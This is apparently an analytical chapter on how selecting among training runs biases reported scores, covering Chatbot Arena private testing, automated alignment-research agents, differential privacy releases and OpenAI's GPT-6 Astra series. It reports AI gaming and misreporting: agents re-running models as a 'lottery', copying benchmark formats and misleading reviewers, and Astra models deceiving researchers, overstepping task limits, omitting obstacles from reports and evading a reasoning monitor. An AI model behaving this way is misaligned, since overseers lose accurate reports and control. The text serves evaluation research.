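The selected run can differ from a typical one in more than privacy. Researchers have also measured how much models trained with the same recipe vary in other behaviour, and how much the best score in a search overstates the selected model's quality.

### How much models from one recipe differ

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use. They trained models that differed only in their random seeds, then gave them stress tests, which probe specific behaviour outside the usual test data. For example, models that grade eye photographs for diabetic damage had similar accuracy on the ordinary test set but differed more on photographs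 from a type of camera absent from the training data.

If the models' held-out scores are nearly equal and unrelated to their stress-test results, picking the top scorer is almost the same as picking at random, so selecting by score doesn't help avoid a model that does badly on the stress test. A stress test can reveal differences between the models only for failures that the researchers thought to test.

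Averages can hide differences between runs. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) trained four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to carry out tasks with simulated tools. Evaluator models scored their safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Plaut used three seeds for each configuration and found that 84% of the gain from safety training remained after later training for helpfulness.

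Each score in the main results is an average over 24 trained models, one for each combination of four original models, three seeds and two evaluators. A score for one original model is still an average over six trained models. These averages are suitable for evaluating the training recipe, but a developer releases one model, and an average doesn't show how much individual models differ. For example, six models have an average safety score of 2.0 if they all score 2.0, or if five score 2.4 and one scores 0.

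The seed also determined which 72 of the 144 tasks Plaut used for training and which 72 for testing. A difference between seeds could therefore come from the training or from harder test tasks. Three seeds are also too few to find uncommon failures reliably. If 10% of runs produced an unsafe model, all three models would be safe 73% of the time. Even if all three were safe, a developer could say with 95% confidence only that the failure probability is below 63%.

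### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that ranks language models by human votes. A user enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The votes are converted into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from pairwise results that accounts for the strength of each opponent. A model that leads another by 100 points is expected to win about 64% of the votes between them.

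Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that developers could enter several unreleased variants under anonymous names, see the scores privately and publish only the best. From January to March 2025, they identified 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten from Google. Variants on a separate leaderboard for vision models brought Meta's total to 43. They found no private entries from academic labs. The paper's conference abstract does not name Meta, but adds that the developer with 27 variants then published one model, which took second place.

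Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in fewer votes than its competitors.

Their statistical argument is short. If β̂₁ to β̂_N are the measured scores of N variants with the same expected score, and the scores vary at all, then

E[max(β̂₁, …, β̂_N)] > E[β̂ₖ] for every variant k.

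To estimate the size of this effect, the researchers simulated variants with an average score of 1,200. The paper gives two different results. According to a summary, testing 10 variants raises the best score by about 100 points, but according to the main text, testing 20 raises it by about 50.

Such figures depend largely on the assumed spread between scores. If scores are normally distributed, the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 is 1.87 above. The paper's two results would therefore require standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points. In another of its simulations, a weaker family of models can overtake a stronger one if only the weaker family's developer can test many variants.

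#### One model entered twice

In a real test in March 2025, Singh and colleagues entered the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice without telling the operators that the entries were identical. One entry scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, each with a margin of error of about 21 points. Four other models ranked between them.

If those margins are 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 11 points, and the scores of two identical models would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time. The gap is therefore ordinary noise, but a developer who publishes the higher of two such scores gains about 6 points on average, and one who publishes the highest of 27 gains about 22, without any improvement in the model.

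They then entered two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both candidates for release. These scored 1,097 and 1,059, and nine other models ranked between them. The gap is about 2.2 standard errors, which suggests a real difference in what voters preferred. But the paper describes these scores as the extremes the two versions obtained, so they probably exaggerate the difference.

#### The operators' reply

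Arena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed the size of the effect and the claim of special treatment. It said that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that every developer could enter multiple variants if capacity allowed, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025. It also pointed out that the two identical entries had overlapping intervals.

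A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues that the simulation mixes up real differences in quality between variants with luck in their measured scores. According to the note, helping developers find the best variant is part of a benchmark's job, and only the luck misleads readers. In Arena's own simulation, which used real votes, the highest-scoring of 50 identical models gained about 11 points after 3,000 votes.

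This is consistent with the calculation for the duplicate entries, because the benefit of luck falls as the number of votes grows. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, while the number of variants has a much weaker effect. The operators also say that new votes after release reduce the bias further. If equal numbers of old and new votes count towards the score, an 11-point excess halves to 5.5. A score based only on new votes has no excess from the earlier selection, because it tests the winner on fresh data.

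Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes. Arena's policy (2026), last updated in April, marks every score gathered before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. But Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still allows developers to test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a model. Leaderboard readers may therefore see an unbiased score without learning how many variants were not chosen. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score and limit the number of private variants, for example to three at a time.

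#### Learning from the votes

Testing many variants also gives a developer more data. When Cohere went from testing one variant to testing three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in the training mixture from zero to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the result does not measure gains on the live leaderboard. The experiment does show that training on this kind of data can raise a related score. A correction for choosing among a fixed list of finished models would not account for that effect, because training on the data changes the next model.

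None of this measures the safety of the chosen model, since voters judge which answer they prefer. The model with the published score may also differ from the one people can use. The leaderboard's operators said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customized for human preference. They then added the publicly available version to the leaderboard. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said the Llama 4 team had used different models for different benchmarks.

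### Automated researchers who try the lottery

An AI agent can repeat this kind of search much faster than a person. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small language models, including deception and sycophancy. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours, repeatedly proposing a training method, training a model for about 30 minutes, and receiving its score on three to five benchmarks. A shared leaderboard ranked the results.

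A monitor read the agents' work afterwards and flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating. In 26 of these cases, the agent re-ran the same model, hoping that noise would raise the score. One agent called this "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten cases involved training data that copied a benchmark's format, and eight involved attempts to mislead the reviewer. Some cases fell into more than one category.

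The 2.4% is the rate of detected cheating of all kinds, not the share of work that the researchers excluded. Re-runs alone account for 1.6%. One re-run reached the top three on its leaderboard, but the study reported none of the flagged methods as its best.

Even without deliberate re-runs, the winning score would still be partly luck. Chen and colleagues note that each winner is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so its score is biased upwards. As a rough illustration, if a model gets half the questions right on a 200-question benchmark, its score has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. If 150 such models were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest score would be about nine points too high. The study's combined score averages several benchmarks in a different way, so its bias will differ.

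This also affects the comparison with people. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven problems for which researchers submitted ideas. But the researchers submitted only 30 ideas, about four per problem, and could not revise them after seeing results. By the same calculation, choosing the best of four gives an advantage of less than four points. Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

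Repeated searches also gave noisy results. In Chen and colleagues' tests on sycophancy, the best score was 23.3% of the possible improvement with the agents' shared forum and 17.1% without it. It was 29.4% with a literature review and 20.7% without one. They ran each condition once for these comparisons, and report that repeating a condition produced larger differences than these.

#### How the study used held-out tests

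Each problem had one held-out benchmark that the agents never saw. In all ten cases, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on this benchmark. Because the held-out results did not influence the rankings, this is good evidence that the improvement was not just luck on the original benchmarks.

The researchers then used the held-out benchmark to choose which leading methods to put through two further tests. One applied the method to larger models. The other used Petri, an auditing tool in which one language model tries to provoke misbehaviour from another over several turns. This choice used the benchmark as validation data, so the winner's score on it may also be too high. Petri remained a separate test, and there the chosen methods did better than the untrained models on almost every problem.

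Chen and colleagues also audited methods from different parts of two leaderboards. Petri scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer:

| Model | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Most of the improvement came from reaching the middle of the leaderboard. For deception, the top-ranked method was no safer than the mid-ranked one, although a small difference is possible given the margins of error of about 0.6. This design can show whether moving up a leaderboard also improves results on an independent measure. The researchers acknowledge that testing four methods on each of two problems cannot establish that further selection is useless.

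Selection on a single benchmark worked much worse. One team of agents optimized for only one prompt-injection benchmark and closed 70.9% of the gap to a perfect score on it. On two related benchmarks, the same method closed −11.9% and 2.0% of the gap, so it made the model worse on the first and hardly changed it on the second.

#### Faults among the highest scores

The calculations for a faulty model showed that choosing the model with the best score is most dangerous when faults are concentrated among the highest-scoring models. A longer search in the same study came close to that case. Twelve agents spent a week training the 32-billion-parameter model GLM-4-32B against ten kinds of misbehaviour at once, and a separate check rejected models that refused too many harmless requests.

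The highest-scoring submission reached 48.0 but failed the checks because it refused too much. The best submission that passed all the checks scored 21.6, and every submission that scored between the two also failed for refusing too much. In a similar search on a 72-billion-parameter model, all 12 rejected submissions that outscored the eventual winner refused too much. In both searches, choosing by the safety score without the extra check would have selected a model that refused too much.

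The winners also barely passed the check, which rejected a model only if the whole 95% interval for its refusal rating was above a limit. For GLM-4-32B the limit was 1.024. The winner's measured rating was 1.047, slightly worse than the limit, and it passed only because its interval ran from 1.024 to 1.071. When the score rises as the tested property gets worse, a search for the highest-scoring model that passes a noisy test will tend to find such borderline cases.

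In another experiment, agents based on Claude Sonnet 5 tested over 50 solutions on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best solution scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. That solution was chosen by its Petri score, so the 65% is biased upward like any other winning score, and the audit is not independent evidence about the winner.

### Selection data that reappear in the final evaluation

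Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explicitly describe a similar overlap in *ReSI*. Their automated system attacks a language model, tries several ways of training it to resist the attacks, and keeps the version with the largest safety gain among those that remain helpful enough. It then repeats the process with that version. The researchers applied the system to four models, including Qwen3.6-27B, and measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils.

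The following table shows which tests guided the selection:

| Test | Requests used for selection | Requests in the final evaluation | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, harmful requests | 128 | 2,000 | Separate |
| H-CoT, attacks on a model's safety reasoning | 50 | 50 | Overlapping |
| XSTest, harmless requests | 50 | 250 | Overlapping |
| IFEval, instruction following | 50 | 541 | Overlapping |
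| HarmBench, harmful requests | None | 400 | Not used for selection |
| X-Teaming, attacks over several turns | None | 159 | Not used for selection |

The system used H-CoT to choose among models that already had a WildJailbreak attack success rate below 5%. The main text presents H-CoT as a test on attacks absent from the models' training data. This is accurate, but an appendix says the overlapping results "are not independent held-out evidence" because they informed the selection.

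For the final Qwen model, Zheng and colleagues chose the version after 20 steps of reinforcement learning over the one after 50, though the two differed by only three harmful responses. On WildJailbreak, attacks succeeded on 0 of 128 requests for the chosen version and 1 of 128 (0.78%) for the other. On H-CoT, they succeeded on 2 of 50 (4%) and 4 of 50 (8%). The H-CoT rate was again 4% in the final evaluation. Even without any selection, two successful attacks out of 50 would be compatible with a true rate of up to 12%.

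Selection cannot explain most of the improvement. Qwen's H-CoT rate fell from 72% to 4%, far more than a lucky choice among similar models would produce. Results also improved on tests that were not used for selection. The average success rate of X-Teaming attacks across the four models fell from 86.0% to 31.5%. On HarmBench, the attack success rate fell for three models and stayed at 0.25% for the fourth.

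These separate tests are not fully independent, because the language model GPT-4o judged the responses both during selection and in the final evaluation. A search may favour models whose harmful answers GPT-4o tends to miss. The researchers also counted an attack as successful only if GPT-4o gave the response the worst of five ratings. They counted responses with the next-worst rating, which covers explicitly prohibited content that does not directly fulfil the request, as safe.

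Zheng and colleagues warn that their single-run comparisons do not establish statistical significance. They evaluated four selected models, and a second complete search could select models with different weaknesses. Even these four were far from safe against persistent attackers, with X-Teaming succeeding on 17% of its harmful goals against Qwen and 43% against Safin-1.

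## What published releases say about the runs behind them

Developers decide how much of a search to report, and outsiders usually cannot repeat it. In February 2024, Israel's Ministry of Health published a dataset on births in 2014, with a privacy guarantee that does include the search behind it. Hod and Canetti, who designed the method with the ministry, describe it in *Differentially Private Release of Israel's National Registry of Live Births* (2024).

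The dataset has 165,915 synthetic records. Each gives the month of birth, the mother's age, her number of live births so far, the week of pregnancy, and the baby's sex and weight. A statistical model of the real registry, called the generator, produced the records. The ministry published the records but did not publish the generator.

### How the birth data release counted selection

Hod and Canetti first proposed publishing a set of noisy statistics, but the officials in charge insisted on individual records. Generators come in many types, each with its own hyperparameters, and there are several ways to group ages and weights into ranges. One complete set of these choices is a configuration. To find one that worked, Hod and Canetti used Liu and Talwar's method of retraining until a run passes. Each attempt had five steps:

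1. The program picked a configuration at random and trained a generator on the registry with ε = 4.
2. It drew synthetic records from the generator, discarding implausible ones, until it had as many as the registry.
3. It altered the synthetic dataset so that no record was unique, because officials considered unique records unacceptable even if they were artificial.
4. It compared the result with the real data on eight acceptance criteria, adding noise to each measurement. The eight measurements together had an ε of 0.99.
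5. If all eight were within their limits, it stopped and released the dataset. Otherwise it started again.

An attempt therefore comes to 4.99, and the selection method doubles this to 9.98. The doubling applies to the tests as well as the training, so a developer who forgot the tests would report only 8. The total has no extra term for a maximum number of attempts because the program had no maximum and would have run forever if nothing had passed.

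Adding up the ε values of all the attempts would have given a much larger total than doubling does. If 10% of attempts pass, a developer has to allow for 29 attempts to have a 95% chance of success, and the total ε could then reach about 145. But doubling ε from 4.99 to 9.98 still weakens the guarantee a lot. An output can be at most 147 times as likely on one dataset as on a neighbouring one when ε is 4.99, and at most about 21,600 times as likely when it is 9.98.

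Hod and Canetti acknowledge that a total ε of 9.98 is high from a theoretical perspective. They wanted a total below 10, which is around the middle of the range for earlier releases. Their tests on public data had shown that an ε of 1 or less did not produce good enough records.

#### The acceptance criteria

The ministry's experts and outside researchers helped to choose the criteria and set the limits in advance. The published results are:

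| What the criterion measures | Limit | Published result | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest error in any table of counts, as a share of all records | 1% | 0.44% | 0.01 |
| Largest ratio between real and synthetic counts for a single field | 1.4 | 1.284 | 0.30 |
| Largest error in the average number of births per mother | 0.3 | −0.014 | 0.01 |
| Largest error in average birth weight | 100 g | 28.6 g | 0.17 |
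| Largest error in the average week of pregnancy | 1 week | 0.06 weeks | 0.02 |
| Error in the coefficients of a regression that predicts birth weight | 30 | 27.2 | 0.43 |
| Difference in that regression's prediction error | 5 g | 0.35 g | 0.04 |
| Share of synthetic records without a closely matching real one | 5% | 3.9% | 0.01 |

The true error cannot be −0.014; the added noise produced that value. Noise can also let a bad dataset pass. The experts would have accepted a ratio of up to 2 in the second row, but Hod and Canetti lowered the limit to 1.4 so that a dataset at or above 2 would pass this test by luck at most 5% of the time.

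That 5% applies to each attempt, and the program keeps making attempts until one passes. If only 10% of attempts pass all the tests, up to half of those passes could be bad datasets that got lucky. The published result makes it unlikely that the ministry released one of these. The noise in that result had a standard deviation of 0.135, so a true ratio of 2 or more would give a reading as low as 1.284 in only about three of every 10,000 attempts.

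Selection also biases the published results slightly, because an attempt is more likely to pass when the noise is favourable. For six of the eight criteria, the result is inside the limit by more than three standard deviations of the noise, so the bias hardly matters. The ratio in the second row is less than one standard deviation below its limit of 1.4, so its true value could well be above the limit. Hod and Canetti published the noise level with each result, so users can take this into account.

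The procedure's listed outputs are the dataset, the noisy test results and the chosen configuration. The list omits the number of attempts, and the proof that the privacy loss only doubles depends on keeping that number secret.

#### Narrowing the search on public data

Most of the exploration used American records. The United States has published detailed birth data for decades, including all six fields that Israel planned to release. Hod and Canetti took a 2019 sample about the size of the Israeli registry, tried each possible configuration several times, and kept those that passed all the criteria at least 10% of the time. Every configuration they kept used PrivBayes, an algorithm that builds a network of the statistical relationships between fields.

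These experiments also guided the division of the privacy budget. The ε of 4 for training was the lowest that still gave a reasonable chance of passing. The experiments did not use Israeli families' data, so they added nothing to those families' privacy loss. If Israeli births had been very different from American ones, the final search would have taken longer or never finished, but the privacy guarantee would still have held.

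#### What the figure leaves out

The guarantee covers one birth, and the dataset contains only single-baby births. A mother who gave birth twice in 2014 has two records, so her limit is 19.96. The ministry also treated the exact number of records as public, although that number depends on which records remained after cleaning.

Hod and Canetti list several improvements that they found too late to use. They could have avoided the 0.43 for the regression coefficients, which would have lowered the total from 9.98 to 9.12. They also found an error in the sensitivity calculation for the prediction-error criterion. Sensitivity is the most that one record can change a measurement, and it determines how much noise the measurement needs. A guarantee that counts every attempt still depends on correct sensitivity calculations.

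### VaultGemma

In 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model that it trained from scratch with DP-SGD. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) state a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. It protects one sequence of 1,024 tokens (word fragments).

A sequence may contain several short documents or part of a long one. The training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate records. For a document that appears in seven sequences, the general rule for groups of records gives a weaker guarantee, with an ε of 14 and a δ of about two in 100,000.

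#### The runs before the final run

To plan the final run, Google trained other models and fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's loss from its size, the number of training steps and the amount of noise relative to the batch size. For each combination of model size and noise, the researchers did the following:

1. They trained seven times with different learning rates.
2. They fitted a parabola to the seven final losses and took its lowest point as the best learning rate.
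3. They trained five times with different numbers of steps and fitted a curve that predicts the loss for other numbers.

The final model was trained for 100,000 steps with an average batch of about 518,000 sequences, both chosen using the combined predictions. Its loss was within 1% of the predicted value.

Sinha and colleagues do not say which data these earlier runs used, and their privacy accounting covers only the final training procedure. The ε of 2.0 applies to the whole process only if the earlier runs did not use the private training data.

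The bounds for random stopping would not apply to this search even if its runs had used the private data. Those bounds cover a search that releases one of its own runs, but Google used the losses of all the runs to set up a new one. The composition rule could cover this search, but only with a privacy guarantee for each of the earlier runs.

The practical risk from the settings is probably small, because a few numbers chosen from smooth curves can reveal very little about any one sequence among trillions of tokens. But this is a judgement, and a differential privacy guarantee is meant to provide a proof instead.

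Google also tested whether the finished model had memorized its training text. The researchers took about a million passages, gave the model 50 tokens from each, and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They found no exact or approximate copies, while every version of Gemma trained without differential privacy had produced some. This is good evidence that the model doesn't reproduce its training text, but it doesn't show whether the search leaked information. Information leaked through the choice of learning rate, for example, would not appear as copied text.

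### What a privacy statement should contain

Ponomareva and colleagues advise saying whether a guarantee includes tuning. Papernot and Steinke advise reporting the privacy loss both with and without tuning if the total is too high. Hod and Canetti say the total must include every step that uses the original data, from transforming it and choosing a type of model to tuning and evaluation. They warn that if any of these steps is not private, the release may not be differentially private at all.

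Applied to the two releases, this advice gives the following comparison:

| | Israeli birth data | VaultGemma |
|---|---|---|
| What the guarantee protects | One birth | One sequence of 1,024 tokens |
| δ | 0 | At most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| ε of one run | 4.99, including the tests | At most 2.0 |
| ε of the whole process | 9.98 | Not stated |
| Data used to narrow the settings | Public American records | Not stated |

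Part of the difference between the headline figures, 9.98 for the birth data and 2.0 for the web text, is that the first includes selection and the second may not. Even the single-run figures can't be compared to show which data have weaker protection, because the protected units differ so much. A birth record contains everything the dataset says about that birth, whereas a person's life story on the web could fill many sequences.

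Random stopping requires the developer to keep the number of runs secret, but readers of a safety report need to know how many models failed before one passed, particularly if the developer changed the training recipe after each failure. A developer who wants to publish the number of runs and also give a privacy guarantee has to use an accounting method that allows it, such as composition, and accept a higher ε.

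### GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI's releases in the autumn of 2026 show how much outsiders can learn about a model that failed its safety tests and the one that followed. On September 28, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave the reasons, as reported in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026). The model did poorly on alignment tests, was more deceptive than earlier models, and was more likely to overstep the limits of a task to complete it. It had also tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

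OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, together with GPT-6.2 Sol, a model for everyday work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, goes through the company's summary of its safety results. The comparisons in it are with GPT-6 Astra, the model released in September, and not with the withheld GPT-6.1 Astra:

- Both new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests.
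- Both were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.
- GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing that it was in a test.
- In some tests, it was better at evading a monitor that reads its written reasoning.
- OpenAI adjusted both models' refusals of high-risk requests after finding that they had become easier to jailbreak, meaning to trick into ignoring their safety rules.

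The released model, GPT-6.2 Astra, probably did better than the withheld one, GPT-6.1 Astra, on at least some measures of deception, since GPT-6.1 Astra was reportedly more deceptive than its predecessors and GPT-6.2 Astra mostly matched GPT-6 Astra. This evidence is indirect because it combines a press account of one model with a summary of another. The released model also got worse at reporting obstacles, which is a matter of honesty too.

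Mowshowitz is sceptical even of the unchanged scores. He thought GPT-6 Astra was badly aligned to begin with and expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, so he sees similar scores as a sign of losing ground. His concern is stronger for a model that recognizes tests more often, because a model that behaves well only when it notices a test can pass without being safe.

#### Whether the tests were the same

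OpenAI publishes a system card, a report on safety testing, with its major releases. In the cards from September to November, it reused some alignment tests and introduced others. *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of whether the model respects warnings and the decisions of an automatic reviewer. The same two tests appear in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update from October 7, and in its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra.

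The October 7 update and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) include a test named "Blocker Deception", which is not in the contents of the September card. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the alignment of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

Tests with the same name may differ in their questions, grading or required score. Jain's reported reasons also describe kinds of behaviour without naming tests, so readers can't match GPT-6.1 Astra's failures to tests that GPT-6.2 Astra later took.

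The same tests can mean something different for a later model. Six days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI revised it to clarify which alignment tests it had built only after training the model. Those tests could not have influenced the model's training. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, the September tests were about 11 weeks old, and their results could have influenced how it trained the new model. OpenAI also warned in the revision that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

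#### What the record does not establish

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra and released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later. The reported reasons and the safety summary do not establish whether GPT-6.2 Astra came from a new training run, from further training of GPT-6.1 Astra, or from a project already under way. The public record therefore does not show that OpenAI retrained until a model passed.

Version numbers are not a reliable guide to what happened to a model either. GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra had different outcomes, and OpenAI published the card for Terra on October 26, four weeks after the news about Astra.

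An earlier failure can weaken a later pass if the developer uses the failure to change the training, but not if the developer simply repeats the recipe. One reported failure also means only that at least one model failed the tests.

### A documented retest

SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organization, recorded one smaller cycle of failure, change and retest in detail. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of whether the model would help someone misuse biology. SecureBio received access on October 26, sent OpenAI preliminary findings on October 30, received updated versions on November 6 and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the release.

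One benchmark tests whether a model will help evade the screening that companies use to catch orders for dangerous DNA. In OpenAI's products, the model can refuse requests for this help, and separate classifiers can block the exchange. SecureBio tested versions without the classifiers to measure the model's refusals alone. Earlier pre-release models had refused every request under these conditions, but the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%. It sometimes replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and continued to help, but the methods it gave could still work for the dangerous sequence.

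After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused 100% of the requests. The versions with full production safeguards had refused all of them throughout, so ordinary users would have been blocked either way. SecureBio still considers the first layer important, because a jailbreak might get past the classifiers and OpenAI can switch them off for trusted customers.

The second result is weaker evidence than a first-time pass would have been, because OpenAI knew which benchmark had exposed the problem when it made the change, and SecureBio used the same benchmark to check it. The 100% score shows that the change worked on those requests. Checking whether it also works on unfamiliar ones would require a test whose results OpenAI had not seen.

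SecureBio's account is useful because it includes the failed version. A report on only the final version would have shown 100% and omitted the 2.1% and the change that followed. SecureBio describes six configurations: two with the classifiers off, one with no biological safeguards, and three with production safeguards.

All six versions used the same underlying checkpoint with different safeguards, so they were not separate training runs. On a test of virology knowledge, the four versions that SecureBio plotted scored between about 59% and 62%. SecureBio's full report reviews the assessment against AEF-1, a standard for transparent independent evaluations. But even open evaluators can count only the versions they receive, so the number of models that OpenAI trained and rejected before October 26 would have to come from OpenAI.
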